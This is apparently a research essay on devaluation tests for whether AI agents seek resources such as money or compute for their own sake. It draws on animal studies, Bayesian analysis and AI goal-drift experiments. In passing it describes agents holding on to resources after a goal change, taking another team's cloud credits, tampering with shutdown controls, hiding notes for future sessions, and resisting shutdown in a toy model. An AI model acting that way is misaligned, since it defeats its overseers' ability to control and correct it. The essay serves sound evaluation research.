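On the water wall, the birds could choose between red and white tokens, which bought the same water at the same price. On average, they earned 3.65 white tokens for every red one, as Skinner might have predicted. But the ratio for individual birds ranged from 0.35 to 10.04, and the experimenters advise caution in interpreting the result.

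The experimenters later reversed the conditions for five of the birds, which now had free water at home and were short of food. These birds still earned white tokens, and now spent nearly all of them on grain. They stopped earning green and red tokens altogether once these took 25 pecks each and white ones took only one. When the experimenters raised the requirement for white tokens instead, it had to reach as many as 100 pecks in some cases before the birds' earning of them fell by a similar amount. The layout may explain part of the difference. While only the water wall gave out tokens, white ones were a hungry bird's only way to get grain, so it had reason to keep earning them even when each took many pecks.

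### More uses, but not always more value

The number of uses a token has doesn't alone determine how much pigeons want it. In *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, Tan and Hackenberg (2015) tested six new pigeons, raising the number of pecks required for each kind of token step by step from one, on a scale that went up to 1,500. As the requirement rises, a bird at first pecks more to keep up its intake, then beyond some point starts to give up. Adjusted for how much the birds consumed at the lowest requirement, this turning point averaged 331 pecks for food tokens, 215 for the white general tokens and 99 for water tokens.

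The comparison puts the general tokens at a slight disadvantage. They took an extra peck to spend, and the birds were short of both food and water when working for them, but short of only one when working for each specific token. In a later phase, Tan and Hackenberg therefore kept the birds short of both throughout and offered the tokens in pairs. The order stayed the same, with food tokens ahead of general ones and general ones ahead of water tokens.

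The birds spent most of their general tokens on water when the other token on offer bought food, and most of them on food when the other token bought water. A tester who wants to know what a general token is "for" would therefore get a different answer depending on what else was available that day. After one use is devalued, an agent may keep pursuing the resource because of another use that it hardly bothered with before.

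People may be closer to Skinner's prediction. *Evaluation of Generalized and Specific Token Reinforcement* (Traxler, 2018) compared tokens that could be exchanged for salty snacks, for items from a small market of food and drinks, or for money on a gift card, and found that tokens were worth more the more they could buy.

The pigeons earned far fewer tokens when they had little need for food or water. In Andrade and Hackenberg (2017), *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, four birds earned an average of 236 tokens of all kinds per session when they got all their food and water there, and 44 when both were freely available at home. When Andrade and Hackenberg stopped the token lamps from lighting but left the rest of the procedure in place, the birds kept working at 78% of their previous rate, so most of the remaining work didn't depend on any fondness for the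 lamps. When tokens bought nothing, the birds nearly stopped earning them within a few sessions.

### A boy who had eaten enough

The closest thing to an ordinary devaluation test on a general token involved a child. *Using Progressive Ratio Schedules to Evaluate Edible, Leisure, and Token Reinforcement* (Russell, 2013) had children aged seven and eight with developmental delays do tasks such as math problems for snacks or tokens. Each reward took more work than the last until the child said "I'm done." The point at which a child stops, called the break point, is a measure of how much the reward is worth.

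One boy had a break point of 10 for snacks and 11 for tokens. He spent every token on snacks, although he could have chosen toys, so snacks seemed the obvious candidate for what he ultimately wanted. Russell then let him eat as much as he liked for ten minutes before each session. His break point for snacks fell to 0, but his break point for tokens stayed at 11, and he spent all his tokens on toys and games instead.

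Russell had widened the choice of toys at the same time, which might have made the tokens more attractive. But when the boy later had the wide choice without eating snacks beforehand, his break points for tokens and snacks were both only about 7. *Using progressive ratio schedules to evaluate tokens as generalized conditioned reinforcers* (Russell, Ingvarsson and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in two children: eating first lowered the break point for snacks but not for tokens.

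In an earlier stage of the thesis, with only five minutes of snacks beforehand and the original few toys, the boy worked up to a break point of 9 for tokens and then refused to exchange them for anything. He may have wanted the tokens for their own sake. But he also had a long history with tokens at school, and he may have been working from habit, trying to please the adult in the room, or hoping for something better than what was on the list. In a passage from *Contingencies of Reinforcement* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation has posted, Skinner remarks that money, too, reinforces people even when they don't exchange it. That could be because they have come to love money, or because they expect to spend it one day.

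In the pigeon experiment by DeFulio and colleagues, each exchange period lasted until the bird had spent all its tokens, so the experimenters could tell what each token was for from what it bought. But people can leave money in a bank for forty years, and an AI agent may never use its spare access rights. The experimenters also knew every use a token had, because they had created both uses and taught them to the birds over many sessions. People can value money for uses they have only heard about, and nobody has a complete list of those.

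### Hunger in general and one food in particular

Experiments on rats separate a general want from a specific one in a different way. If a rat learns that a clicking sound means food is coming, and separately learns to press a lever for food, the sound will later make it press more, even though the sound and the lever were never paired. Psychologists call this *transfer*. In *general transfer*, the sound makes the rat press more for a food other than the one it signals. In *specific transfer*, the rat has two levers that earn different foods, and the sound makes it favor the lever that earns the signaled food.

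Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, tested general transfer in 24 rats, measuring whether a sound that signaled one kind of pellet made them press a lever that earned a second kind. For an hour before the test, eight rats could eat the pellets that the sound signaled, eight could eat a third kind not used in training, and eight got nothing. The sound increased pressing only in the unfed rats, so eating either kind of pellet removed the effect.

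In an earlier study by Peter Holland, general transfer persisted in hungry rats that had an aversion to the food the signal predicted. Lingawi and colleagues see this result as a problem for the idea that general transfer depends on the value of the predicted food. But the two findings make sense together if the effect depends on hunger rather than on any one food. A hungry rat with an aversion to one food still has reason to want others, whereas a full rat has little reason to want any food.

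Specific transfer is more disputed. It survived in Lingawi and colleagues' rats even after an hour with one or both of the foods. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, found that an hour with one food abolished the effect for that food but not for the other. They attribute this to the long exposure dulling the rat's idea of how the food tastes, regardless of the food's current value. They agree that a general loss of hunger abolishes general transfer.

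General transfer, like the pursuit of money, continues when one food is removed. But a sound isn't a resource, because the rat can't save it up or exchange it for anything, and no one supposes that the rat is working out which of its goals the sound might serve.

Garofalo and Robbins (2017), in *Triggering Avoidance*, had 38 volunteers squeeze and move a joystick to avoid loud, unpleasant noises in a space game. The volunteers also learned that a certain background picture went with another noise, which no movement of the joystick had ever prevented. When that picture later appeared, they gripped the joystick harder, even after the experimenters had taken away their headsets and they could no longer hear any noise. The extra effort no longer served any purpose, so rival ends can't explain it. A tester who sees an agent go on seeking money or compute therefore has to consider this kind of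 leftover motivation too.

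## What continued pursuit is evidence for

When an agent keeps seeking a resource after a devaluation, the tester has four main explanations to weigh:

- T: the agent wants the resource for its own sake.
- C: the agent wants it only for the candidate end.
- R: the agent wants it for rival ends.
- A: the agent acts from a learned association, like the volunteers who gripped a joystick harder when there was no noise left to avoid, or it doesn't believe that the resource has become useless.

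An agent can have several of these motives at once, so each letter stands for the claim that its motive is the main one. How much continued pursuit favors T depends on how likely each explanation was beforehand and how likely the agent would be to continue if it were true.

### Putting numbers on the four explanations

Suppose the tester initially gives T a 5% chance, C 45%, and R and A 25% each. These numbers are invented, but C should get the largest share because the candidate end is the tester's best guess.

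If T is true, the agent will almost certainly continue, so we assign continued pursuit a probability of 0.95. If C is true, the agent will almost certainly stop, so we assign 0.05 to allow for an occasional slip. We assign 0.90 under R, because an agent with rival ends has nearly as much reason to continue as one that wants the resource for its own sake. We assign 0.60 under A, because associations fade and some doubtful agents give up anyway.

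Bayes' rule tells the tester to multiply each starting probability by the chance of continuing, then divide by the total:

T: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
C: 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225
R: 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.2250
A: 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.1500
Total: 0.4450

The new probability of T is 0.0475 / 0.4450, or about 0.11. The agent did what an agent that wants money for its own sake would do, but the tester should still think it about 89% likely that something else is the main motive. The first three rows of this table give the results for all four explanations, and the last two give the results for better tests.

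| | T | C | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 45% | 25% | 25% |
| The agent continues | 11% | 5% | 51% | 34% |
| The agent stops | 0.5% | 77% | 4.5% | 18% |
| It continues, and the resource serves no end | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% |
| It continues, the resource serves no end, and A's chance is only 0.10 | 44% | 21% | 12% | 23% |

Stopping is much more informative than continuing. The agent is about 2.3 times as likely to continue if T is true as if T is false, but almost 12 times as likely to stop if T is false as if T is true. These figures are called *likelihood ratios*. A tester who sees the agent stop can be fairly confident that it had no strong desire for the resource for its own sake. It could still have a weak one, because an agent with a weak desire will also stop if getting the resource takes more effort than the resource is worth to it.

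The likelihood ratio of T to R is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so continued pursuit barely distinguishes a miser from someone with bills to pay. Repeating the test doesn't help much either. R starts out five times as likely as T, and it would take 30 independent repeats to make them equally likely. The repeats wouldn't be independent anyway, because a saver who has rent to pay this week will also have rent to pay next week.

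To do better, the tester has to change the test so that R and A make continued pursuit unlikely. If the resource serves no end, R's chance of continuing drops to 0.05, the same as C's. T then rises to about 20%, and A becomes the leading explanation at 65%. A cellar key would give the same result, because the test would remove any end the tester might suspect the key serves. If the tester also ensures that the agent believes the resource is useless and isn't acting from habit, A's chance of continuing falls to 0.10 and T reaches about 44%.

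That is still less than even odds, because T started at only 5%. If T had started at 20%, with the other three explanations scaled down to make room, the best version of the test would raise it to about 79%. If T had started at 1%, the same test would raise it to only about 13%. Even with a 20% start, the ordinary test would leave T and R at about 36% each.

### One environment fits many reward functions

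Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* study a mathematical version of this problem, in which they try to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the field, they noted that behavior in a single environment may fit infinitely many reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016) start from this difficulty in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

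Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward or adding 5 to each never changes what an agent does. An agent that finds every state equally rewarding may do anything, so no experiment can rule out that it is indifferent and happens to behave this way. Amin and Singh set these cases aside as matters of representation. They focus on cases where two reward functions really differ but both make the observed behavior the best choice in the environment studied.

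For example, suppose an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. It may value only x. But it might also value square y a little, and so choose a shortest path that passes through y. Similarly, if y is money and x is what the money buys, a tester who sees the agent get money on its way to x can't tell whether it also values money for its own sake.

The experimenter can test whether the agent values y by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives a rough estimate of y's value relative to x. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth, seven extra steps reduce the value of x to 0.8⁷, or 21%. An agent that prefers y must therefore value it at least about a fifth as much as x.

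Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs surprisingly few of them. If the experimenter can decide where every action leads from every state, they can sort the states into pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Each choice shows which of the two the agent prefers. Each experiment can test all the pairs at once, which rules out half the remaining candidates for the agent's favorite state. The same method finds the agent's least favorite state.

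For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state's reward lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will tolerate. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, it takes about seven rounds to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to measure the rest.

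An experimenter with this much control could put an agent in a state where it has money but can never spend it. By comparing that state with the best and worst states, the experimenter could measure how much the agent values money for its own sake. The experimenter wouldn't need to list the other ends the agent might want money for, because the money would be useless for all of them, including any nobody had thought of.

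The proof relies on assumptions that most real tests fail to meet. The agent has to behave optimally in every environment, which means it understands each new set of rules and acts on them. This assumption rules out explanation A entirely. The agent's reward function also has to stay the same throughout. The experimenter has to know what all the states are and see what the agent would do in each one, including those it never visits. If the agent cares about something missing from the experimenter's list of states, such as what the experimenter thinks of it, the measurements will be wrong. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that behavioral measures of goals depend on what researchers have already assumed about goals and agents, including that someone can list the goals.

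Amin and Singh call complete control over an agent's environment unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls. The agent lived on a grid of 100 squares, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest. The experimenter saw what the agent would do from every square. With a single maze, even the best of many estimates was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. When the experimenter chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes.

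With 25 mazes drawn at random, the largest error was still 0.97 at best. That is accurate enough to find the square worth 10, but the error could almost completely hide a square worth 1. A weak desire for money would be just as easy to miss. Varying the situations is therefore not enough, and testers do better to choose ones in which the remaining explanations would lead to different behavior.

Most earlier work could tolerate the ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that such work aimed to imitate an agent's behavior in environments where the agent had already been observed. Any reward function that fits the behavior is enough for that. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone wants to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, such as one where money no longer buys anything.

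### How a means can become an end

The 5% starting probability for T was only an illustration. To choose a better number, a tester needs some idea of how an agent could come to want a resource for its own sake.

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill writes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that its worth lies only in what it will buy. But he argues that people associate money so strongly with getting what they want that many come to desire it for its own sake. As evidence, he says that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing as the desires it could satisfy weaken.

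Mill describes a natural devaluation test, in which the ends lose their appeal and the pursuit gets stronger. His evidence has the usual weakness, because he doesn't mention the new desires that replace the ones that fade with time. A man of eighty who no longer cares about travel or parties may worry more than before about nursing care, and may want to leave something to his grandchildren.

Mill also believed that people desire nothing but happiness. He reconciled this with the love of money by saying that money becomes part of a person's happiness, so that merely having it makes them happy. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore called Mill's admissions about money and virtue a "naked and glaring contradiction" of his argument. A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute, because if possession itself pleases the miser, no change in what money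 can buy will remove that pleasure, and the miser will behave as if money were a terminal goal.

Mill's distinction between desire and will, in the same chapter, is more important for testing. He says that people can go on willing something out of habit when they no longer desire it. A retired trader who checks share prices every morning may love money, or may just be following a forty-year habit. So a long association between money and satisfaction can lead to T or to A, and both make the trader likely to keep checking.

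The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives can become independent of the needs they grew out of. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a rich banker, and a miser who learned thrift in poverty may keep hoarding long after he has escaped it. If Allport was right, knowing that someone first wanted money for food gives us little evidence about why they want it now.

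Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argues that people will train AI agents to complete tasks reliably, and that many tasks are easier with more power, such as more compute or wider access. An agent that gets power and then completes its task earns a reward, so training strengthens whatever inside the agent led it to get power. After this happens across many kinds of task, Turner thinks there is a decent chance that the agent will seek power for its own sake, even when no plan calls for it. It might habitually reserve a little more compute than it needs, "just in case."

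The trainer in Turner's argument has the same difficulty as the tester. An agent that wants power for its own sake and an agent that wants it temporarily for its assigned task may both start by acquiring power, and rewarding that action could strengthen either motive. The argument shows how an unwanted motive could develop, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. It is therefore a reason to raise the starting probability of T above zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing a number.

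In both Mill's explanation and Turner's, a resource is more likely to become an end if it has many uses. Mill says that much of the strength of people's desire for power and fame comes from associating them with all the other things they want. In Turner's argument, power earns rewards in task after task, while the key to one cellar would earn them only in tasks that involve that cellar. The many uses of money and power therefore make a terminal desire for them more plausible, but also harder to detect, because they raise the probability of R too.

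A tester shouldn't assume that a useful resource has become an end simply because the agent has used it for a long time. Andrade and Hackenberg's pigeons had earned tokens for both food and water over many sessions, but they nearly stopped within a few sessions once the tokens bought nothing. Perhaps pigeons are less prone than people to start wanting a means for its own sake, or perhaps that change takes decades.

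### A fund manager told to stop chasing profit

AI safety researchers use the term *intrinsification* for when an AI system first seeks something like money or power as a means and later adopts it as a lasting goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) looked for early signs of this in a simulated stock market. The experiment amounts to a devaluation test on profit.

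Arike and colleagues had a language model manage the portfolio of an invented firm, Apex Capital. The model's instructions gave it the overall goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It was to pursue profit first, as a step toward that goal, until the fund's assets passed a threshold such as $5 billion. After that, it was to buy low-emission stocks and sell high-emission ones. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters. The fund reached the threshold on schedule whatever the model did, but the model had to check the fund's assets to notice. The researchers measured what it did over the next ten quarters. In one version, it also received news stories and emails that encouraged it to keep pursuing profit.

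They scored two kinds of failure from 0 to 1, relative to how the same model invested when emissions had been its only goal from the start. One score measured how much of its available budget the model failed to put into low-emission stocks. The other measured how much of the portfolio remained in stocks the model should have sold. They ran each condition with 20 random seeds on four models from 2024.

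GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, even without the emails and news stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs, but after 64 quarters of profit-seeking with the added pressure, it scored 0.72 out of 1 for failing to sell. The paper describes this in one place as minimal drift, which is hard to reconcile with so high a score. Across models and conditions, failures to sell were larger than failures to buy. This matters for devaluation tests because keeping something is different from pursuing it, and an agent that keeps old stocks may simply have neglected to sell them.

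An experiment by Arike and colleagues can't show whether the models that drifted came to want profit for its own sake. A language model's *context* is the running record of instructions, messages and past actions that it reads before it acts. The researchers emptied the context at the end of the profit phase but left the portfolio and the instructions in place, and drift no longer rose with the length of that phase. This rules out the explanation that larger portfolios were harder to manage. It can't separate T from A, because the model itself doesn't change during a run, so any new desire or habit it picked up along the way would be in the record they erased.

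In a more revealing variation, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages from the profit phase but replaced everything the model had done in reply with random strings. The more of these replies the record contained, the worse the models did afterward, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. A model that continues a pattern of random strings can't be doing so because it values profit. Arike and colleagues conclude that the models drifted mainly by copying the pattern of their earlier behavior, which belongs under A. They treat the random-string result as only suggestive, because most of the correlations between the two experiments were not statistically significant.

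In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were told to maximize profit for 30 quarters while messages urged them to care about emissions, and they hardly drifted. But several drifted when they took over partway through from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and could read the record of its trades.

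They also reversed the two goals, so that the agent pursued low emissions first and profit afterward. GPT-4o mini ran the 32-quarter first phase and the next ten quarters, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of zero within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. These models are unlikely to have grown attached to low emissions, since GPT-4o mini had done all the work toward that goal.

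Some of the drift probably came from misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini did not follow its goal perfectly when its instructions didn't specify that the budget included stocks the fund already held. When Menon and colleagues made this explicit, it consistently succeeded. A tester who sees an agent hold on to a resource should check whether anyone clearly told it to give that resource up.

Both sets of experiments suggest that someone testing a language model should give A a high starting probability, especially when the model has a long record of pursuing the resource in front of it. They have little bearing on Turner's argument, which concerns desires that training produces. Arike and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper, issued as a *Technical Report* (2025), that they studied only goals given in a prompt, not goals acquired in training.

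### Whether the motive matters

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much can go wrong when an AI system values a means for itself, even slightly. Its main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in the common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to reach a stepping stone, but each attempt has only a small chance of success. The stepping stone has a reward of −1, and the agent can either stay there or move on to the real goal, which has a large reward. After one step at the goal, it returns to the common state.

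Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. The agent earns 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step. An agent with the correct rewards crosses the stepping stone as quickly as it can.

Now suppose its designers mistakenly give the stepping stone a reward of 1 instead of −1. With this reward, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while going around earns 101/102, or about 0.99. An error of 2 points, in a world where the goal is worth 100, therefore makes the agent switch from the best behavior to the worst, which is staying on the stepping stone for a true reward of −1 per step.

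Mistakes of this kind are easy to make, because people's choices reflect what they expect to gain later as well as what they enjoy now. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning rewards from human choices assumes that people choose whatever is immediately rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people instead judge each step by where it leads, the method will learn to reward each state for its usefulness, and so make the tester's mistake of treating a means as an end.

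Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with rewards learned in this way. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also apply the idea to survival. If the designers want an agent to shut down, and the agent gets some reward for each step toward shutting down, it may stay on to keep taking those steps.

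In these examples, the difference between T and an instrumental goal determines whether the agent ever does what it was built to do. An agent that wanted the top rung only as a way to reach the key would have left the rung. But Marklund and colleagues note that their theorem covers only the three-state example. The effect depends on the real goal being hard to revisit and the stepping stone being easy to stay on.

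There is also a case that the distinction matters less for power and compute. Like the plumber who keeps the wrenches, a capable agent that does many kinds of jobs has good reason to keep some spare compute and savings. If the jobs never run out, the agent always has reason to acquire more, and a person who loses control of a server to it is no better off if the agent wanted the server only as a means. On this view, even a habit of reserving compute "just in case" is to be expected from a competent agent with an instrumental goal, so it provides little support for Turner.

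This objection is right about the danger at the moment when an agent takes something it shouldn't have. But the two motives can still lead to different behavior when holding the resource gets in the way of the work. An agent that wants compute for its jobs should give some up if that gets the jobs done better, while an agent that wants compute for its own sake may let a job fail in order to keep it. The motives may also call for different remedies. Assigning the spare compute to someone else's urgent project might satisfy an agent that cares about all its users, but not one that wants the compute itself.

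If a company cancels a project and its agent keeps renting servers, the company has learned that canceling the project isn't enough to make the agent stop. It can take the servers away without knowing why the agent kept renting them. But it needs to know the motive to decide whether clearer instructions will prevent this next time or whether the agent needs retraining.

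## What it takes for a resource to serve no end

An agent's continued pursuit of a resource is better evidence of a terminal goal when the resource is useless. But a resource can be useless for the agent's current task, for any purpose the tester can think of, or for any purpose at all. Only a resource of the last kind completely rules out the possibility that the agent wants it as a means to something else, and such a resource is hard to create.

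### Three grades of irrelevance

A resource is *task-irrelevant* if it doesn't help with the goal the tester assigned. Suppose a tester assigns a company's AI agent to sort invoices and offers it the password to the marketing department's archive. The archive contains no invoices, so the password is task-irrelevant, though it might still help with the agent's other duties.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used a control of this kind with ten language models. Each simulated work task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving cloud credits out of another team's budget. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it in about 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task and about 1 of 210 if it didn't. This suggests that they mostly took it to complete the task. The one exception would be harder to interpret, because a shortcut that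 doesn't help with the task may still serve another end.

A resource is *list-irrelevant* if it helps with none of the ends on the tester's list. The tester lists everything the agent might want the password for and blocks each use in turn. This method can fail if the list is incomplete. If the list covers every rival end, continued pursuit raises the probability of a terminal goal to 44% for the tester who started with 5% for a terminal goal and 25% for rival ends, and who has already dealt with habit and disbelief. If there is a one-in-five chance that an agent with rival ends has one the list missed, such an agent continues with probability 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, and the 44% falls to 32%.

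A resource is *goal-irrelevant* if everything the agent could bring about with it, the agent could also bring about without it. In symbols, let W be everything the agent could bring about if it took the resource, and N everything it could bring about if it left the resource alone. The resource is goal-irrelevant if

W ⊆ N

which means that every member of W is also in N. The members are what Tarsney calls lotteries: they give the probability of each possible outcome, because agents can seldom make an outcome certain. A password that raises the agent's chance of success from 60% to 70% is therefore not goal-irrelevant.

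The outcomes have to leave out who holds the resource. Otherwise "the agent has the password" would be an outcome the agent can reach only by taking it, and nothing could meet the definition. They include everything else, such as what the agent knows, what the tester thinks of the agent and what happens after the test.

This definition covers ends that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't mention what the agent wants. The tester still has to know what the agent can do, but that depends on locks, networks and rules, which are usually easier to investigate than an agent's desires.

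Under this definition, a resource that works can also be goal-irrelevant. For example, a second key to the wine cellar opens the door as well as the first, but it is goal-irrelevant for a drinker who can't lose the first key or lend it out.

### Why the resource needs a price

Suppose an agent cares only about outcomes. Whatever its ends are, the best result it can get with a goal-irrelevant resource is no better than the best it can get without one, because every result in W is also in N. If taking the resource has a cost c greater than zero, then

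best(W) − c < best(N)

Suppose the invoice agent's best result is worth 10 with or without the password, and getting the password means leaving one invoice unsorted, which loses 0.1. The agent gets 9.9 if it takes the password and 10 if it doesn't. No end it could have would justify taking the password. If it understands all this, isn't acting from habit and takes the password anyway, it wants the password for its own sake.

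Taking a free resource doesn't prove that an agent wants it, because an agent that doesn't care either way may take it too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that adding options without taking anything away can't lower the best result an agent can expect, but may not raise it either. In Tarsney's model, an agent that finds two options equally good picks one at random, so half of all indifferent agents would take a free password. Real agents may accept whatever someone offers them.

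Suppose an agent that wants the password takes it 95% of the time. If an indifferent agent takes it 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.9. If indifferent agents accept 90% of offers that require giving nothing up, the ratio is about 1.06. It rises to 19 if taking the password means giving up something that an indifferent agent would sacrifice only by mistake, say 5% of the time. Repeating the offer without that sacrifice would help identify an agent that picks at random, but not one that always says yes.

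The sacrifice required to get the resource has to matter to the agent. A one-second delay is no sacrifice for a program that doesn't care about time. The tester can check this by offering something dull, such as a blank text file, for the same sacrifice. An agent that also accepts the blank file either doesn't care about the sacrifice or habitually accepts offers.

### Six ways to remove a resource's uses

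Testers can remove uses in several ways, and each leaves some behind.

| Method | Uses it removes | Uses it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Close every exchange | Buying, hiring and bribing | Physical uses, impressing people, waiting for trade to resume |
| End the agent's time horizon | Anything after the end | Uses before the end, and anything the agent can leave to others |
| Give the agent more than it can use | Spending an extra unit | Insurance against loss, outranking others, keeping the resource from them |
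| Guarantee the outcome by other means | Helping with that outcome | Helping with any other outcome |
| Equalize payoffs with and without the resource | Earning a higher payoff | Ends that the payoff doesn't measure, such as saving effort |
| Invent a token with no familiar meaning | Uses outside the test | Satisfying curiosity, preparing for a use the token may turn out to have |

None of these methods alone reliably makes a resource useless as a means to the agent's goals, but some make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, if the tester closes every exchange and leaves the agent no future to plan for, the agent has no reason to save its money for when trade resumes.

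Giving the agent more than it can use works only if the agent keeps track of what it has. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), a language model moved around a virtual environment with a budget of coins. It sometimes acted as if it had run out, even though it had plenty left and had access to its balance. Such an agent might keep collecting coins because it thinks it needs them.

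Unlike money, an invented token such as a blue triangle is new to the agent, so old associations are less likely to explain why the agent pursues it. But an agent that ignores the token may still want money for its own sake. The token is therefore more useful as a comparison, like the blank file, than as a substitute for the resource under test.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

The fourth method closely resembles the definition of intention proposed in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire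 destroys Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

Under this definition, agents intend their means as well as their ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. Supplying the beans therefore doesn't show whether the robot wants them for their own sake. The tester has to guarantee the coffee and see whether the robot still tries to get the beans.

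When a resource is convergently useful, a tester has to guarantee many outcomes. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, when none of these would be enough alone. They therefore refine the definition to use the smallest set of outcomes that accounts for the choice. To explain why someone saves money, a tester might have to guarantee the rent, a school trip and dental work all at once. If the person then stops saving, the reasons were in that set. If not, at least one reason lies outside it, which may be a love of money or a bill the tester forgot. Goal-irrelevance is the limiting case, in which the agent can get every outcome without the resource.

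Ward and colleagues apply their definition to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, one agent always found the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so the coin alone wasn't its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues admit that checking every relevant set of outcomes would be infeasible even in this game.

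They also prove that this kind of behavioral test identifies an agent's actual reasons under two assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every variation of the environment, and it must choose the action in question over the alternative only when it gains by doing so. The second assumption is needed for ties, because a robot with nothing better to do might fetch the beans even once the coffee is certain. Adding a small penalty for fetching them makes this assumption unnecessary.

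Telling an agent that an outcome is guaranteed can change more than the tester intended. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made the model recognize what the text was, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A tester who tells an agent "you already have all the money you need" runs a similar risk, and should keep the wording of the two conditions as close as possible.

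### Compute that disappears with the task

Suppose a tester is checking whether the invoice agent wants compute for its own sake. The agent has 500 invoices to sort on a machine with four processors, and the tester offers it sixty more processors. When the task ends, the tester takes back all the processors and wipes the machine.

Wiping the machine removes most later uses of the extra processors, but the agent could still use them before the wipe. It might finish sooner, check its work twice or spend the spare capacity on a chess problem. The tester therefore limits the agent to four programs at a time, which the original four processors already run at full speed. The sixty new processors share this work but don't let the agent compute anything more or any faster.

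The tester also has to make sure that the agent can't keep the processors or pass them on. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built tasks that show how easily something can outlast its official end. In one, an agent could tamper with the controls that were about to shut down its machine. In another, it could hide notes for future sessions. Hidden notes would be less of a problem here, because the agent could write the same notes with four processors. But the extra processors would be useful if the agent could postpone the wipe until somebody lifted the four-program limit, or transfer them to another agent, so the tester blocks both.

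Two smaller uses remain. Extra processors could serve as spares if one breaks, so the tester arranges for automatic replacements whatever the agent decides. The agent might also accept or refuse the offer for the sake of other users, so the tester takes the sixty processors from a machine that nobody else can use and that runs whether or not the agent accepts.

The tester then sets a price: the agent loses five correctly sorted invoices from its finished batch. In separate runs, the tester makes one of three offers at this price:

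- sixty processors without the four-program limit, in a version of the task where they would let the agent sort 100 more invoices
- sixty processors with the limit, which makes them goal-irrelevant
- a blank text file, which the tester also deletes at the end.

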